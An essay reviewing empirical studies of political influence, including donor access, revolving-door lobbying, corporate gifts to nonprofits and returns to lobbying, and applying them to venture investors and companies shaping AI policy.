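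Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, tried to separate belief from interest among technology founders, the people venture firms finance. In February 2017, they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies (16 percent) and excluded 88 people who were neither US citizens nor residents. The median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital.

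About 75 percent of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 83 percent favoured higher taxes on people earning over $1 million. Yet 82 percent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70 percent opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. Their views on regulation were closest to those of Republican donors. Asked to choose among four combinations of views, 60 percent of founders picked taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes without tightly regulating business, compared with 35 percent of Democratic donors.

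Founders have an interest in light regulation, so the researchers also asked about cases where the founders had nothing to gain. Half the sample judged whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and 93 percent said it was. The other half judged whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays, and 96 percent said it was. Among the general public, 61 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans called the florists' price increases unfair.

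Another experiment varied the industry named in the statement that regulation "does more harm than good". Founders' agreement was 0.78 points higher on a four-point scale when the statement named technology than when it named finance. The gap was the same size among Democratic donors, so self-interest may not explain it. In the researchers' survey of Stanford students, computer science majors were already less favourable to regulation than biology majors.

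The survey by Broockman and colleagues is good evidence that many people in the technology industry dislike regulation for reasons beyond their own companies, though they do not claim that interests are irrelevant. The survey covered founders, not investors, and took place before governments were considering laws for developers of large AI models. Giving an opinion about regulating florists also doesn't require spending money. A founder may sincerely dislike all regulation but pay to fight only the rules that threaten their own company.

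### Three tests for investors in AI

Outsiders can't observe investors' motives directly, but the public record allows three rough tests: whether a position shifts when holdings change, whether anyone argues against their own interest, and whether people with similar stakes disagree.

If financial stakes drive positions, investors should change what they say when they buy or sell. Dario Amodei held his views on AI risk before Anthropic existed. Marc Andreessen published his essay against AI regulation in June 2023, six months before his firm led a funding round for Mistral, so the Mistral stake cannot explain the essay. However, the firm had already invested in other startups that regulation might have hurt.

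A reversal in either man's financial interest would be a much better test, but neither has had one. Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares in 2023, but he was starting a government job at the time, so the job could explain any change in what he said. Andreessen Horowitz may soon provide a better case, once buyers have paid for its stakes in Cursor and OpenRouter. If the firm then defends open models less, without new evidence about their risks, its earlier position will look more like self-interest.

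Hogarth, an AI investor, also seems to have argued against his own interest when he called for a slower race. Elon Musk supported California's SB 1047, although it could have covered his own company, xAI. It is hard to tell where either man's interest lay, because a slower race might have protected Anthropic, one of Hogarth's holdings, from competitors, and SB 1047 would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing. Arguing against interest is convincing only when the person clearly gives something up. Dustin Moskovitz did so when he moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which suggests that personal profit does not drive his support for AI safety work, though he may still want the company he backed to succeed.

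OpenAI and Anthropic are the best example of disagreement between parties with similar stakes. Both sell closed models, and their last private valuations were within 15 percent of each other, but OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability and Anthropic backed a rival bill. Investors have split in a similar way. General Catalyst and Lightspeed have both invested in Anthropic and Mistral, but only General Catalyst signed the open letter on open weights.

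Financial holdings alone don't determine a policy position. But when two similar companies disagree, they may have different commercial strategies rather than different beliefs. Anthropic benefits from its reputation for caution, so supporting liability could be good business for Anthropic but bad for OpenAI.

### Whether donors get better meetings

The effect of donations on policy is difficult to measure because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. A senator who votes the way a donor wants might have voted that way without the money.

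In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) solved part of this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members of the group about a bill to ban a chemical. All the planned attendees had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices to receive emails describing the attendees as "local campaign donors". The other 127 received emails describing them as "local constituents".

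| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other local staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. A member of Congress or chief of staff met with donors in eight of 64 offices (12.5 percent), compared with three of 127 (2.4 percent) for constituents. With so few meetings at that level, the size of the effect is uncertain, although a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

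The experiment provides little evidence on whether donations change laws. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. The experiment may also understate what very large donors can expect, because the emails mentioned no amounts and did not say that the visitors had given to the legislator they wanted to meet. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a politician may court people who have donated elsewhere, partly to discourage them from funding an opponent. Super PACs such as Fairshake and Leading the Future rely on politicians' fear that they will fund an opponent.

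Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This is compatible with donors getting more access to members of Congress, since the law requires cities to answer records requests, while members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

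### What a lobbyist's connections are worth

Companies pay former officials well to lobby for them, but the reason could be expertise or contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two by studying lobbyists who were former congressional staff and whose old boss left office. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law, so a sudden fall in the lobbyist's revenue measures the value of the connection.

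Leaving out some control variables, they estimated this equation with lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008:

**ln Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + β × Pᵢₜ + γₜ**

Here R is the revenue of lobbyist *i* in half-year *t*, and P is the number of serving politicians the lobbyist used to work for. The term α captures lasting differences between lobbyists, such as ability. The term γ captures changes that affect every lobbyist with ties to the same party and chamber, such as a lost election. The coefficient β measures how much revenue changes when a lobbyist loses a connection.

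When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had sat on a powerful committee such as Finance or Appropriations. An initial estimate for members of the House was smaller and not statistically significant, although former staff of those on the Ways and Means committee, which writes tax laws, lost substantial revenue.

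The $182,000 measures the business a lobbyist takes part in, not lost pay. If four lobbyists serve one client, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues count the whole contract for each of them. The study left out lobbyists whom a company employs directly, such as Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, because no reports show what each of them earns.

The finding shows that clients pay for access, but not that access gets them better laws. Clients might overestimate the value of access, or mainly want early news of a committee's plans. The firm's outside lobbyist, K. Scott Raab, once worked for Senator Mitch McConnell, who retires in January 2027. Based on the study's average, Raab would lose about a quarter of his revenue when McConnell leaves, though one case could easily differ.

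### Corporate gifts and nonprofits' comments

Officials who distrust a company may trust a charity or research group that makes the same argument. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined whether corporate gifts affect what nonprofits tell regulators. The researchers matched most of the public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by the charitable foundations of large American companies.

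They found three patterns:

- In the year after a company's gift, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule on which the company had also commented.
- The nonprofit's comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did, especially soon after a gift.
- When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule used language closer to the company's.

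The comparisons account for the tendency of some companies and nonprofits to work on the same subjects, but two explanations remain. Nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may fund groups that already agree with them just when those groups can be useful. Bertrand and colleagues think such timing is possible but not very likely. Even if no nonprofit changes its position, regulators who don't know about the gifts can misjudge how much independent support a company has.

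An agency can discuss an argument at length and then reject it, so such discussion is limited evidence of influence. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that the binding text did not change in about two thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment.

The research design also misses much of the money in AI policy. It covers company foundations, but the largest gifts to AI safety groups come from individuals such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Venture firms and their partners can fund non-profits that don't name their donors. Many decisions on chip exports also take effect without prior public comment.

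### Small chances of large gains

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimates how much lobbying changes the chance that a proposal becomes law. Kang tracked 538 energy policies, rather than bills, through the 2007–2008 Congress because Congress often moves a policy from one bill to another. For example, a solar tax credit from a failed energy bill became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, and energy companies and trade associations reported spending $607.9 million on lobbying.

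The lobbying Kang studied changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average. Opposing lobbies partly cancelled each other out, but even a group that lobbied alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances by 1.2 points. The spending could still pay off because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group. A 1.2-point change in the chance of gaining $500 million is worth $6 million, twice what the lobbying cost. Kang put the average return at 137 to 152 percent.

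If these estimates held for AI, a $3 million lobbying campaign would pay off only for someone with more than $250 million at stake, since 1.2 percent of $250 million is $3 million. The hypothetical fund with $120 million to lose from a ban on open-weight models would spend more than it could expect to gain. Andreessen Horowitz's assumed loss was $426 million, so a 1.2-point change would be worth about $5.1 million to its funds. The partners' 20 percent share of that would be only about $1 million, less than the campaign cost. This suggests that a purely financial case for the firm's lobbying depends on larger stakes, cheaper influence or benefits across several laws.

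Kang's (2015) estimates of high returns to lobbying depend on a strong assumption. Lobbying reports don't divide spending by policy, so Kang inferred the figures by assuming that groups keep spending on a policy until another dollar of lobbying would bring in only a dollar. The high returns therefore partly reflect the assumption that groups spend their lobbying money efficiently. Kang also warned that an interest group's presence in Washington may keep some policies off Congress's agenda, an effect the study did not measure. That effect could be the most valuable one for AI investors who mainly want fewer rules.

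If political money were such a good investment, companies would be expected to spend more of it. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) and argued that most donations are not investments. People give because they care about politics and enjoy taking part. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary, the review found that over 75 percent of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions.

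Political giving by the AI industry is also puzzlingly small compared with what policy could be worth. AI companies and their leaders gave political groups more than $180 million by September 2026, while America's private companies worth $1 billion or more had a combined value of $5.3 trillion. Not all of these are AI companies, but a policy that raised their total value by a tenth of a percent would be worth $5.3 billion, about 29 times the gifts. Kang's model offers a different explanation from the 2003 article. In the model, the average dollar of lobbying earns a good return but the last dollar only pays for itself, so companies stop spending while the sums are still small.

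The midterms made it possible to compare these explanations. After a poor result, donors seeking profit should give less unless they expect the next campaign to go better, while donors who give from conviction may well continue. The gifts Leading the Future receives before the 2028 elections will therefore be some evidence of its donors' motives.

### Studies of capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasize some goals. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems officials address (agenda-setting), and 13 described direct advocacy.

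Interviews can reveal channels of influence that leave no public record, such as private briefings. But they record what experts think is happening, and none of the 17 experts in this study could observe what officials would have done without the companies' involvement. The interviews also covered the AI industry in general, so they cannot show whether venture investors have any influence separate from that of the companies they fund.

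In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) argues against new AI laws because of the risk of capture. Dickinson expects Google and Facebook to shape any rules meant to restrain them, and would rely mostly on existing law on fraud, contracts and negligence. The argument rests on history and theory, and the article does not measure AI lobbying. Wei's experts would count the lack of an AI law as possible evidence of capture, whereas Dickinson sees a new law as an opportunity for it. Both could be right about different laws, so anyone alleging capture has to specify what officials would otherwise have done.

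In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to find the sources each comment cited. After they removed duplicates and very short submissions, 2,664 comments remained, including 709 from businesses.

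Businesses supplied less evidence than other organisations. In the researchers' model, a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which may mean companies leave legal arguments to their associations. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of it.

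The results are evidence against one form of capture, in which companies win by submitting more technical material than anyone else. Tran and colleagues could not test whether officials were persuaded, because many of the proposals had not led to rules. Companies may also cite little because they have better ways to reach officials, such as a lobbyist who is "regularly the first outside call." The study put all businesses in one category, so it cannot separate investors from AI developers or from companies that oppose them.

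Conflicts of interest can also reach officials through academic work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies including Databricks, World Labs and Anyscale. Andreessen Horowitz has backed World Labs and Anyscale. A note later added to the article said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

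Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can delay the rules that would produce that evidence, as it did with tobacco. They quote Casado, who wanted no new regulatory approach until researchers understood AI's additional risks. His argument is reasonable if the evidence will arrive in time, but much less so if developers control most of it and have no duty to share it.

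The undisclosed ties should make readers more cautious, but they don't show that money shaped the article. The other 12 authors, for whom Casper and colleagues report no such ties, signed the same text, so people with different interests agreed on it. The five authors with ties may still have influenced the wording, but an outsider can't tell from the finished article.

### The data that would give a better answer

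The equation for lobbyists' revenue could also help to separate belief from interest among investors. A researcher would replace revenue with a score for an investor's position, such as support for limits on open weights, and replace connections with the size of the investor's stake:

**positionᵢₜ = αᵢ + β × stakeᵢₜ + γₜ**

α captures an investor's lasting outlook, and γ captures news that affects everyone, such as the release of Kimi K3. β should be close to zero if investors simply buy what they have always believed in, so a β clearly above zero means that positions move with stakes. An investor could still change their mind first and sell afterwards, so the best evidence would come from changes in stakes that the investor did not choose, such as Beijing's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, which affected Benchmark's profit.

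Researchers could use open letters, comments to regulators, donations and podcasts to find out when investors took their positions. Investors' holdings are harder to determine because funding announcements list the investors but seldom include the size of each stake. Anthropic's stock market listing may help, because US rules require managers with more than $100 million in listed shares to report them every quarter. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed should therefore have to disclose their Anthropic shares, and researchers could then check whether either firm's arguments change after it sells.

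Measuring the effect on policy would require better records of lobbying. Federal reports would have to state which side a client took on each bill, how much it spent and which officials it met. The European Commission already discloses its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Researchers would also need the drafts that lobbyists send to legislators, to compare with the final text and with the legislators' own earlier drafts. Andreessen Horowitz's December 2025 outline for a federal AI law would be a good first document to compare, because it is public and leading Republicans reportedly worked from it.
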